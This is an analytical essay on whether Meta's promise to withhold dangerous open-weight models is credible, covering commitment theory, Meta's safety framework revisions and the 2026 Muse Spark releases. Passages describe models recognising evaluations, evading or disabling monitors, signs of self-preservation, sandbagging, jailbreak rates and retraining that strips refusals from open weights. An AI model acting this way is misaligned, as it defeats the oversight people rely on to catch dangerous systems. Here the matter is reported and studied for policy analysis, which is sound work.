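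These stronger devices matter more because an open release cannot be undone. Suppose a device stops a forbidden release 95% of the time, and Meta faces ten independent decisions about such releases. The chance that the device stops all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over twenty decisions, it falls to about 36%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all ten, the device would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

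A commitment device that works 95% of the time might be good enough for debts, because a borrower who misses one payment can make it up later. James I's lenders waited years for their money, but they got it back. If Meta openly releases one dangerous model, it cannot get the model back by keeping its promise about the others.

The 60% figure depends on the decisions being independent, which they would not be. The same founder would make all of them, probably with similar advice and under similar pressures. If a single fact about him, such as whether he takes the promise seriously, determined every decision, the chance of no failure could be as high as 95%. It could also be lower than 60% if the pressure to release grew with each model. Only models that meet the trigger count as tests of the device, so a long record of harmless releases is little evidence of how it would perform.

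Schelling suggests a way to catch a failure earlier. He wrote that if you want to stop a man from kicking a dog, you should threaten him with a small punishment for each step he takes towards the dog. Similarly, a rule could require Meta to publish its test results and give a month's notice before releasing any model's weights, with a penalty for skipping either. Outsiders could then see a violation while there might still be time to stop the release.

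### Why a promise should sometimes change

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew could know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the first order or the one who begged to be released. The question is fairly easy to answer in the story because everyone knows the song takes away a man's judgement.

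In 2024 Zuckerberg described a case in which he would hold a model back, and in 2026 he wrote that withholding capabilities was not the long-term answer. It is hard to tell which view deserves more trust. Competition may have distorted his judgment. He may also have learned something in those two years about what people do with these models, in which case the later view deserves more trust.

New evidence could show that Meta had drawn the line in the wrong place. A capability that looked alarming in a test might give attackers little practical help, perhaps because the hard part is getting the materials. Or another company might already have published an equally capable model, so that withholding Meta's would deprive honest users of a tool and barely hinder criminals. A rule that made no allowance for such facts would do harm, and Meta's managers would have good reason to abandon it.

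A binding rule can respond to facts if its writers specify in advance which facts matter. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can depend on things people observe later, so choosing rules over discretion does not mean doing the same thing whatever happens. A rule might allow release once an independent laboratory finds that a public model has the same dangerous capability. Independence matters because a company that judged this for itself could almost always find some comparable model. Even a well-judged exception carries a risk, because if every developer adopts it, a single careless release frees all of them to publish.

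Meta could also make its rule quick to tighten and slow to relax. If it had to wait six months before loosening the rule, it could still act on new evidence, but it could not rush the change in response to a rival's product launch. Users would go without the model for those six months. That is usually much less harmful than a mistaken release, although it could be serious if people needed the model to defend themselves against one that was already public.

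Binding can also fail by restraining the wrong person. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses a standard example of self-binding in a 1979 book, and many writers have described constitutions as self-binding too. His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disobey any royal command that breaks the law. By then Elster had changed his mind about constitutions. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits a criticism from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people always bind others and never themselves. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He added that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

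Seip's remark is a useful test of any safety rule at a company with a controlling founder. A rule that stops Meta's engineers from publishing a model without Zuckerberg's approval may prevent careless releases, but it does not restrain him, because it cannot stop a release he wants.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A founder could make his promise more credible by giving the decision to someone more cautious than he is, much as Ulysses relied on a crew that would refuse his orders. Economists have studied this idea most closely in central banking. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation without lower unemployment.

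In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People would then expect less inflation, because they know the banker is less tempted to create it. The banker could still respond to events, which a fixed rule might prevent. Rogoff found that the best choice is someone who cares more about inflation than the public does but still cares about other things. A banker who cared only about inflation might let unemployment soar after a sudden rise in oil prices.

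A founder could follow the same reasoning and choose someone who worries more than he does about misuse but would still approve a release when the evidence supported it. He would have to accept some decisions he disliked. Sánchez-Cuenca warns that giving a delegate more independence makes the arrangement more credible but also makes it easier for the delegate to use that power against whoever granted it. A very cautious delegate might block every open model, including harmless ones that Meta had good reason to publish.

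The economist Bennett McCallum replied to this work in 1995 that delegation only relocates the problem. If people cannot trust a government to resist inflation, it is hard to see why they should trust it to leave the central banker alone. It may be able to dismiss him, change his instructions or decline to enforce his contract. In the model above, the founder's amendment cost becomes the cost of overruling or replacing his delegate.

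Removing someone appointed to enforce a promise can still be difficult or damaging. In many countries the law protects a central bank governor's term, and a government that sacked one might frighten its lenders. Meta's directors, whom Zuckerberg can replace every year, have much less protection. An outside body that he did not appoint and could not dismiss would be harder to overrule, especially if its reputation depended on never giving way.

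McCallum also thought a central bank might not need a device to bind it to its promise. It could see that trying to surprise people with inflation achieves nothing once they expect it, and stop trying. This is less reassuring about Zuckerberg, because Meta could gain users and influence by publishing a powerful model even if everyone had expected him to break his promise.

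## How Meta's published framework decides that a model is dangerous

In February 2025, Meta published a safety framework, a document in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. Patel had told Zuckerberg ten months earlier that he wished Meta had one. The framework is the closest thing to a written version of Zuckerberg's promise, and on paper its trigger depends on tests rather than on what "we feel".

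Meta (2025) called the first version, numbered 1.1, the Frontier AI Framework, and linked it to voluntary pledges it had signed in May 2024. Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026. Meta still used that name in July, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). But when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, it wrote that the model met the thresholds of the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta did not explain in the announcement whether it had changed any rules or only the title, so it is unclear whether this is a third version.

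### From a disaster back to a test

Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent and works backwards. One is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta then describes a threat scenario, a chain of events that could lead to the disaster. In this case, a small group learns enough science to carry out complex laboratory work. Finally, Meta lists the abilities a model would need to help the group, such as explaining technical papers to a non-expert, and designs tests for those abilities.

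The other biological and chemical scenarios involve skilled, well-funded groups that produce more destructive weapons or invent new ones. The cyber scenarios cover breaking into an organisation's network, exploiting software flaws that would take experts a month or more to find, and running scams on a huge scale.

Version 2 adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta looks at two abilities people need to stay in control, evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, and does not try to list the disasters that might follow a loss of control. A model could defeat an evaluation by recognising the test and behaving better while it lasts, or defeat monitoring by disabling the monitors or hiding its actions from them.

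Meta's framework covers a disaster only if Meta can describe how it would happen, the harm would be catastrophic, people could not already cause it by other means, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. Meta leaves slower harms to its other safety processes. It also lists nuclear weapons and machines such as drone swarms as emerging risks but has not set thresholds for them.

### Moderate, high and critical

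Meta first rates a model's pre-mitigation risk, the risk it poses before Meta adds any safeguards. Version 2 has three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Meta may deploy it.
- **High:** Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta may deploy it only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower.
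- **Critical:** Continuing to develop the model could already substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the deployment it has planned.

After adding safeguards, Meta assesses how much risk remains (the residual risk). It uses this second rating to decide whether it can deploy a high-risk model.

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a "material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is an "essential controlling factor". Version 1.1 explained that the second phrase means the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Patel's smallpox example shows the difference. Suppose a group would have needed two more years to work out why its sample had failed to grow, but a model found the fault in a week. The model was a material factor in the attack, but did not uniquely enable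 it, because the group would eventually have found the fault without it.

In its change log, Meta says "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. That overstates the change for high risk, because in version 1.1's table of thresholds only a critical model had to uniquely enable a scenario. A high-risk model had to provide "significant uplift", meaning a significant improvement in performance on important tasks, so the smallpox model would probably have been rated high risk under either version. The new wording matters more at the critical level, which a model can now reach because of what it might contribute inside Meta, before any outsider uses it.

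### What Meta loosened and what it tightened

| Subject | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk model | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical-risk model | "Stop development" while Meta looks for adequate safeguards | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
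| Access to a high-risk model inside Meta | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" |
| Kinds of risk | Chemical and biological, cyber | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control |
| Network in the main cyber scenario | Fully patched, with the best available security practices | Security typical for that kind of network |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
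| Published account of the decision | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| Open weights | Meta intends "to continue to openly release models" | Meta shares weights where this is consistent with the framework |

Version 1.1's "Do not release" rule had an implied exception, since the document also called for reducing a high-risk model's risk to moderate and described such restrictions as lasting until Meta could mitigate the risk. But in the passage on testing, Meta wrote flatly that it would not release a high-risk model externally. Version 2 replaced the prohibition with permission to release under certain conditions.

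The change at the critical level is larger. Under version 1.1, Meta would stop developing a model if it could not mitigate a critical risk. Version 2's table lets Meta continue if the risks are "acceptable", which it does not define. But the explanation below the table requires Meta to first implement and test safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. On that reading, version 2 is stricter than version 1.1, which let Meta resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards.

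Meta may have had a practical reason for dropping the word "stop". Both versions count fine-tuning and evaluation as development, so a complete halt would also prevent Meta from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Still, an employee could easily see whether a project had stopped, and could tell a journalist or a regulator if it had not. It is much harder to show that Meta was wrong to call a risk acceptable.

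Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called version 2 of the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", citing its wider range of risks and new reports. This description is fair on scope. Version 1.1's appendix defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, although its introduction also covered models that match them. A company behind its competitors could use the appendix definition to exclude most of its models. Lambert, for example, ranked Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models.

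Version 2 also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in one of the risk areas. Meta now has to examine more of its models for more dangers, but it has more discretion over how to respond when it finds a danger.

### What counts as passing

The framework is most precise about cybersecurity. Meta first gives a model simple hacking puzzles, sorted into categories, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not deploy it before running harder tests. This first test is quite sensitive, because a model that solved each puzzle on only 13% of single attempts would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.87^10) of solving it at least once in ten, and so would reach the threshold.

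The second is much harder to trigger. Meta's examples of a high-risk result are breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, and producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta does not set a score at which a model becomes high-risk for biological and chemical weapons. It compares the model with human experts where it can, and relies on judgement for the rest. As an example of how well the safeguards must work, Meta says the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when someone uses typical techniques to get around its refusals.

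A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of those hostile requests and still pass. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time. One unsafe answer is far less than someone would need to build a weapon, and Meta notes that it may set a higher standard for a more capable model or a riskier deployment. But these passing thresholds are low for safeguards that are supposed to reduce a high risk to a moderate one.

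For loss of control, the examples include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, for models capable enough to need closer examination. All five MASK scores in the scorecard of Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* meet this standard, the lowest at 44.1%, so it doesn't exclude much.

### Releasing the weights of a high-risk model

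Under Version 2, Meta judges whether a model's safeguards will work in the planned deployment, a test that is much harder to pass with open weights than with an app. No level of pre-mitigation risk rules out open release by itself. The following example uses an invented model and invented results.

Suppose Meta trains a model and plans to publish its weights. Its testers remove the model's refusals, give it software tools and train it further on biology, because Meta has committed to estimating the most an open model could do in other people's hands. They find that the model could help a small group with little training make a known biological weapon. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the model's risk as high.

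Engineers then train the model to refuse such requests. It refuses 95% of them, but 70% when an attacker tries to trick it. If Meta ran the model in its own app, it could also filter the answers and close suspicious accounts, and might reasonably judge the residual risk to be moderate.

For the open release, Meta must also consider people who can retrain the model. Its testers spend a day retraining it, and the refusal rate falls from 95% to 10%. The filters don't help because they are not part of the weights. The residual risk is still high, so Meta is not allowed to publish the weights. It could keep the model closed, or train a new one without the dangerous biological material and repeat the assessment.

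For open weights, then, residual risk should usually be close to pre-mitigation risk. If Meta applied version 2 strictly, it would rarely publish a model it had rated high risk, so the result would be much the same as under the old "Do not release" rule.

Meta has left itself room to apply the framework less strictly. It says only that for open weights it "would additionally consider" adversaries who can retrain a model, and it sets no minimum for how much retraining the safeguards must withstand. The 80% and 40% thresholds cover refusals and attempts to get around them, so the model in the example would pass both.

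Meta may also take into account an attacker's money, computing power and access to laboratories. A small group with little training may not know how to retrain a large model, but one skilled person could do it and post the result for the group to download. Meta would therefore be wrong to discount the group because it lacks that skill.

A rating for one kind of deployment is also weak evidence of the risk in another. Meta found that Muse Spark Contemplating's residual risk was moderate or lower in its "deployment context as a chat interface within Meta AI". That finding could not justify releasing its weights. Meta recognises this problem in Version 2, which gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of when Meta would update a model's preparedness report.

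### When a rival releases a similar model

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework measured danger against what people could already do, so any release by a competitor could make Meta's next model look safer. The framework covered a disaster only if nobody could already cause it "with existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. A rival's release could also stop a Meta model from uniquely enabling an attack, because attackers could use the rival's model instead.

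Read literally, Version 1.1's definitions of critical and high-risk models both left out a model that fully enabled an attack if one other model could do the same. A critical model had to be the only one that would enable a scenario, and a high-risk model had to provide uplift without enabling any scenario. Version 2 closes this gap, since such a model would clearly be a material factor.

Meta also changed the comparison, so a disaster now counts if people could not cause it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". All three cyber scenarios likewise compare a model's cost and speed with what would be feasible if frontier AI did not exist. A competitor's release does not affect these baselines. Meta also cannot ignore a new model that others have overtaken if the model is at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found capable of contributing to a disaster.

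Version 2's definition of an uplift study still lets the threshold for danger rise as existing models improve. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing them with a control group that doesn't have it. Under Meta's definition, the control group has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Suppose that people complete 20% of a set of laboratory tasks with textbooks and the internet, 50% when they can also use existing models, and 55% with Meta's new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points compared with no AI but only 5 compared with existing models, which Meta could easily dismiss as minor.

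The smaller figure is useful for estimating how much worse this one release would make things, but it is a poor basis for a threshold. If each new model added 5 points to the last, attackers would gain 35 points after seven releases, and no developer would have found a large increase. Meta does not explain which comparison should decide the rating when the two give different results. The critical threshold also still includes the words "uniquely enable", so a competitor's release could take a model out of that category, though not out of the high one.

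### When the promiser judges the trigger

Under version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level. After the safeguards are in place, the passage on deployment decisions allows either of them to approve deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but a later passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and both work for a company that Zuckerberg runs.

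Naming the two officials is an improvement on version 1.1, because people outside Meta know whom to blame for a bad decision, but it does not make them independent. The framework gives them no fixed terms and no protection if Zuckerberg disagrees with them. Version 2 gives the board only general oversight of compliance. Four months later, in the essay Meta published in August, Zuckerberg described the board's role in approving releases.

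Employees can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises not to punish those who do so in good faith. But the reports ultimately go to Meta's internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. These same people assign the models' ratings, so they would receive any complaint that a rating was too low.

Hobbes's point about interpreters applies here, and the earlier model of a founder's choices left it out. Let J be what it costs the founder to obtain a finding that the rule was never triggered, for example because safety staff resign or leak their objections. He now keeps his promise only if:

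**B < C + the smallest of qF, A and J**

In the earlier example of a large penalty and a hard amendment, C was 4, qF was 100 and A was 20, so a founder who stood to gain 10 from a release would withhold the model. If J is 3, the right-hand side falls from 24 to 7, and he releases it. Neither making the framework harder to amend nor raising the penalty for violating it would help in this case.

This can happen even if everyone at Meta acts in good faith, because the evidence about a model's dangers is often ambiguous and the people who rate the model know how much the company has spent on it. Version 2 guards against one form of self-deception by keeping certain tests secret from the teams that train the model, so that they cannot train it to pass them. But it calls for outside experts only "where appropriate" and gives them no power to block a release.

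Meta has been willing to publish findings that its own models may be risky, so it does not hide every danger. It could not rule out a high pre-mitigation risk for Muse Spark 1.1 in either the biological and chemical domain or the cyber domain. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta reached the same conclusion about Muse Wonder's potential for biological and chemical misuse. But a high rating has little consequence for Meta if it can then conclude that its safeguards work, as it did for both models. Because preparedness reports accompany releases, outsiders mostly see the cases in which Meta decided that the remaining risk was low enough, and they can't easily tell how often it decides otherwise.

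Meta can also easily change the framework itself. The same two officials confirm each new version, and Meta must publish it with a justification. Meta must update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that the company has not been following it. Version 2 does not require a waiting period or anyone else's consent, although some laws now impose duties related to published frameworks.

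Version 1.1 allowed Meta to respond to a critical rating, the worst possible test result, by revising the framework. If a model uniquely enabled a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and check whether other obstacles still stood in the attacker's way. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again, and the model's rating could then fall to high. This is partly reasonable, since a person who can grow a virus may still be unable to spread it. Version 2 dropped this procedure, though Meta may still re-evaluate models after a revision.

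The timing of the April 2026 revision shows that Meta can amend its framework without delaying a launch. Version 2 is dated April 7, and Meta announced it the next day together with its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. In that report, Meta judged that Muse Spark's biological and chemical capabilities had probably reached the high level before safeguards. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" just as it was deploying a model to which the old words might have applied. The timing does not prove that Meta changed the rule to suit Muse Spark, because the model was closed and had safeguards, and version 1.1 might also have allowed its release.

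Preparedness reports are the main check on this process because they let outsiders examine Meta's reasoning. In them, Meta has to describe its tests, its safeguards and why it approved the release, although it may remove trade secrets. But Meta promises each report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not have to mean beforehand. When Meta released Muse Spark Open's weights in October, it published detailed results in the model card but wrote that the full evaluation report would be available "soon". Any serious error that outsiders found in that report would come to light after people had downloaded the model, whereas with a closed model Meta could still correct it.

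## Muse Spark as a test of the promise

In the six months after adopting version 2 of its framework, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, published the weights of a later version, and kept its new best model closed. These decisions test Zuckerberg's promise because Meta had found that Muse Spark might be dangerous without safeguards, and most of those safeguards work only while Meta runs the model.

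### The closed launch in April

On April 8, Muse Spark became the model behind Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as the first of a new family. Meta's earlier Llama models had open weights but got a middling reaction from users, as Ars Technica noted. *Life After Llama* described the closed launch as a pivot away from the open strategy and noted that Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model in a year.

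Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, announced at launch but dated April 28, contains the safety case. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards and as moderate or lower afterwards. It gave the high rating because the model did well enough on the tests that Meta was "unable to rule out the possibility" that Muse Spark could help someone make a weapon, although the company had not shown that it could.

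Some tests covered scientific skills useful for both medicine and weapons. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on VCT, a virology test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and a little above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). On ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures, it scored 87.3%, about ten points above GPT-5.4 and slightly below Gemini. It was weaker with biological design software, averaging 46.2% while both rivals came close to 60%. Overall, Muse Spark was roughly level with closed models that other companies already offered to the public.

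Meta also tested bottlenecks, the difficult steps at which an attacker is likely to get stuck. Here it compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which its scorecard does not name. The scores are out of 100:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
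| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Anyone could already download model A, which beat Muse Spark on the biological test, tied with it on operational execution and trailed it only on chemistry. On this evidence, publishing Muse Spark's weights in April would have given attackers a fairly small advantage over what they already had. Meta's high rating could still be right, because version 2 mostly compares a model with a world that has no advanced AI. But the scores make it harder to argue that safety alone forced Meta to withhold the weights.

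Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate or lower, even before safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking puzzles on a single attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Muse Spark also failed all ten of the longer scenarios in another test, CyScenarioBench.

Loss of control received the same rating, although some results were less reassuring. Muse Spark scored 47.7 on a test of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour when a model acts on its own, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta saw signs of self-preservation in controlled settings but concluded that the model lacked the skills to do much to preserve itself, partly because it struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task.

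### Safeguards that only work at Meta

Meta relied on three kinds of safeguard to reduce the chemical and biological risk. The model refused dangerous requests, other systems detected and deterred people who kept making them, and Meta monitored the long-term behaviour of possible attackers. Of these safeguards, only the refusals can be included in a release of the model's weights.

Muse Spark's refusal score was 98% on BioTIER, the set of biological questions for which Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of a good enough result, and 99.4% on a similar test about chemical agents. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and 88.4%. But Meta tested the deployed system, where the surrounding software may have helped the model refuse, so the scores are weak evidence of how the weights alone would respond.

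Muse Spark was also easier to trick than some of its rivals. Another AI model, adapting its approach over a long conversation, got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those rules cover much more than weapons, so an attacker seeking biological help might succeed much less often. Outside testers also found a few tricks that worked, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch.

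On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, Muse Spark complied 26% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated this result as a baseline for the future because most attacks in this part of its testing assumed that users could connect the model to outside tools, which Meta AI did not yet allow. In July, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API that supports tool use. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can also connect it to tools of their choice.

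Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, made the most awkward outside finding. Muse Spark showed signs of recognising evaluations more often than any model Apollo had tested before. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model hardly ever mentioned that it might be in a test, and Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately underperforming.

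Meta admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that it could not rule this out by observing behaviour alone. Because Muse Spark ran in Meta's own chatbot, the company could watch for surprises after launch and respond to them. The test results therefore supported releasing the model in Meta AI much more strongly than publishing its weights.

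### From closed to open

Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open model in the Muse family, on August 10 with Zuckerberg's essay. ABC News covered both in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). According to the model card that arpecious reproduced in *Optime 30B*, a model on the sharing site Hugging Face, Meta trained Glimmer to imitate the larger Muse Spark, a process called distillation. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a very permissive licence.

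Some of what Muse Spark had learned was therefore already public four months after Meta launched it as a closed model. Glimmer is less than a twentieth the size of the model Meta opened in October, so it probably kept only part of Muse Spark's ability. Its release is weak evidence of whether Meta would publish a large model with the same risks.

Lambert recalled that when Glimmer came out, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company was preparing to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would open the model. On October 12, Meta launched Muse Wonder, its new best model, without publishing its weights. Three days later, the company published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

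Wang explained the difference between Wonder and Spark Open on the day of the October release. He said Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models" for reasons of "both safety and capabilities", as quoted in Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026). He added that Meta meant to keep releasing good open models, that most of the world's AI would run on open models, and that those models should be American.

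Wang's reference to "capabilities" could be about safety or commercial value. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, but it is also worth more to Meta if competitors cannot copy it. This ambiguity also weakened Zuckerberg's answer to investors in 2025.

Wang's policy also depends on how powerful a model is relative to Meta's others, while Zuckerberg's promise depends on how dangerous it is. Muse Spark was Meta's most powerful model in April. A version of it was not the most powerful in October because Meta had built something better, but that did not make Muse Spark any less useful to an attacker. Under Wang's policy alone, Meta could eventually publish every model it made, as long as it built a more powerful one first.

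Waiting has some safety value because Meta can watch how people misuse a closed model before deciding whether to open it, and defenders get time to prepare. But a six-month wait helps only if Meta learns something from it or the outside world becomes better protected in the meantime.

### What Meta changed before the October release

The change Meta has described is extra safety training. Its engineers wrote in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that they had trained the open version further to make it more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta was responding to a real problem, since the model had such guardrails when it earned its excellent refusal scores in April.

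The same post says that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. A base model comes out of the first and longest stage of training, which gives a model most of its knowledge. The extra safety training came after that stage, so it mainly changed how the model responds and did not rebuild its knowledge. Meta's October announcement does not mention filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. If Meta did filter it, the announcement omitted one of the best arguments for the release.

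Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged Muse Spark Open, because it seemed weaker than version 1.3 despite coming out later. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, in which case the training lowered the model's score on a widely used index of general ability by only one point. The index does not measure how well the model can help with a biological weapon.

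Meta wrote that its tests of Muse Spark Open showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and that open releases are part of how safety research advances. The claim about research is plausible, because outside researchers can study the weights directly, which they cannot do through a chatbot. Even if the test results are accurate for the model Meta shipped, they might no longer hold after a day of retraining meant to remove the safeguards. Anyone can run Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted copy of the model, with a single command and without Meta's monitoring.

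In April, Meta had judged Muse Spark's residual risk acceptable with refusals, detection and monitoring together. In October it reached the same conclusion for a later version, probably a more capable one, with only the protection inside the weights and a recommendation that users add their own. There are several ways it could have got there:

- The new training might be so robust that retraining does not easily remove it.
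- Meta might have decided that the people in its threat scenarios would not manage to retrain the model or find a copy that someone else had retrained.
- It might have compared Muse Spark Open with other open models and found that it added little.
- It might have accepted more risk than it did in April.

The most natural defence is that similar models were already public. By that standard, model A's scores already provided much of the justification for publishing Muse Spark in April. Meta could reply that the gap in chemistry mattered, or that Muse Spark was stronger in ways the bottleneck tests missed. If neither is true, Meta either relaxed its standard between April and October or kept the model closed partly for reasons other than safety.

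Test results for a retrained model would settle most of this. To get them, Meta's testers would have to try to remove the refusals, train the model further on biology, and then repeat the bottleneck tests. If Meta's promised full evaluation report covers only the model as shipped, it will leave the central question open, however high the refusal scores are.

### Kept, bent or convenient

One reading is that Zuckerberg kept his promise both times. In April Meta withheld the weights of a model that it thought might be dangerous without safeguards. It then released the model gradually, first through a chatbot, then through a programming interface, and finally as a download with additional safety training. This is roughly what a careful company would do. Meta also published an unflattering risk rating for its first model in a year, which a company that cared only about appearances might have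 avoided.

A second reading is that Meta bent the promise because it needed a strong open model to compete. Wang wanted the world's open models to be American, and Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open models ahead of the best Western ones before that week's releases. Wang had also announced the plan to open version 1.2 two months before Meta published test results for the open version, so the company may have decided to open the model before it finished testing. Still, Zuckerberg had said in April that open models would follow, so Meta did not suddenly change course in October. This reading also depends on Meta having used a lower safety standard in October, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

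On the third reading, safety was a convenient reason for a commercial choice. Zuckerberg had hired Wang in a $14 billion deal because he felt Meta was falling behind in AI, according to Core Memory's May podcast interview with Wang, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. After paying that much to catch up, Meta had an obvious reason to keep the first result from its competitors. By October it had Muse Wonder to sell and could afford to give away a weaker model.

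Here is how the two motives apply to each decision:

| Decision | What caution suggested | What business suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Closed, because Meta rated it high-risk before safeguards | Closed, because it was Meta's best model |
| Muse Glimmer, August | Probably open, because it was small | Open, to attract developers |
| Muse Spark Open, October | Unclear without results for a retrained model | Open, because Meta had a better one |
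| Muse Wonder, October | Closed, because Meta could not rule out high biological and chemical risk | Closed, because it was Meta's best model |

Caution never clearly required Meta to do something that would hurt its business. Suppose a very careful company would have kept Muse Spark closed nine times in ten, and so would a company interested only in profit. Meta's decision to keep it closed would then give no evidence about whether caution or profit was the reason.

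In the earlier model of a founder's choices, B is what he gains by releasing a forbidden model. B was probably small or negative for Muse Spark in April and Muse Wonder in October, because publishing either one would have helped competitors. Zuckerberg would have withheld both even without a promise, so we can learn little from either decision about what he would do if B were large.

Commercial motives are the simplest explanation for the pattern, because Meta kept its best model closed each time and opened only weaker ones. But the safety reasons may also have been true, and Meta's tests in April gave it a real safety reason to keep the model closed. The claim that Zuckerberg broke his promise in October has less support, because no public evidence shows that Meta's leaders thought releasing Muse Spark Open was irresponsible.

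### What would tell the readings apart

Internal dates would help show whether safety drove Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. If Meta made that decision before the model's biological results came in, safety cannot have been the original reason. If it had planned an open launch and changed the plan after seeing the results, that would be strong evidence that the promise, or at least the concern behind it, influenced the decision. For October, records showing that Meta had put off the release because an early version failed a retraining test would also count heavily in its favour.

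Muse Spark 1.3 shares a base model with Muse Spark Open, so much of its knowledge is already public. Meta could have a safety reason for keeping it closed if later training gave it dangerous skills that the open version lacks, and Meta could publish test results showing the difference. If the two models perform about equally well on the biological and chemical tests, Meta more likely wants to keep the better product for itself.

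The clearest evidence would come from a model that is dangerous to release but that Meta no longer gains much by keeping closed. Muse Wonder may become such a model. Once Meta has a stronger one, Wang's policy will no longer be a reason to keep Wonder closed, and developers will probably ask for the weights. If Meta publishes them without showing that the biological and chemical risk stays low after retraining, it will look as if Meta withholds models for being its strongest rather than for being dangerous. If it refuses on safety grounds while competitors give away similar models, Zuckerberg will have given up something to keep his promise.

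## Interest and reputation as reasons to keep the promise

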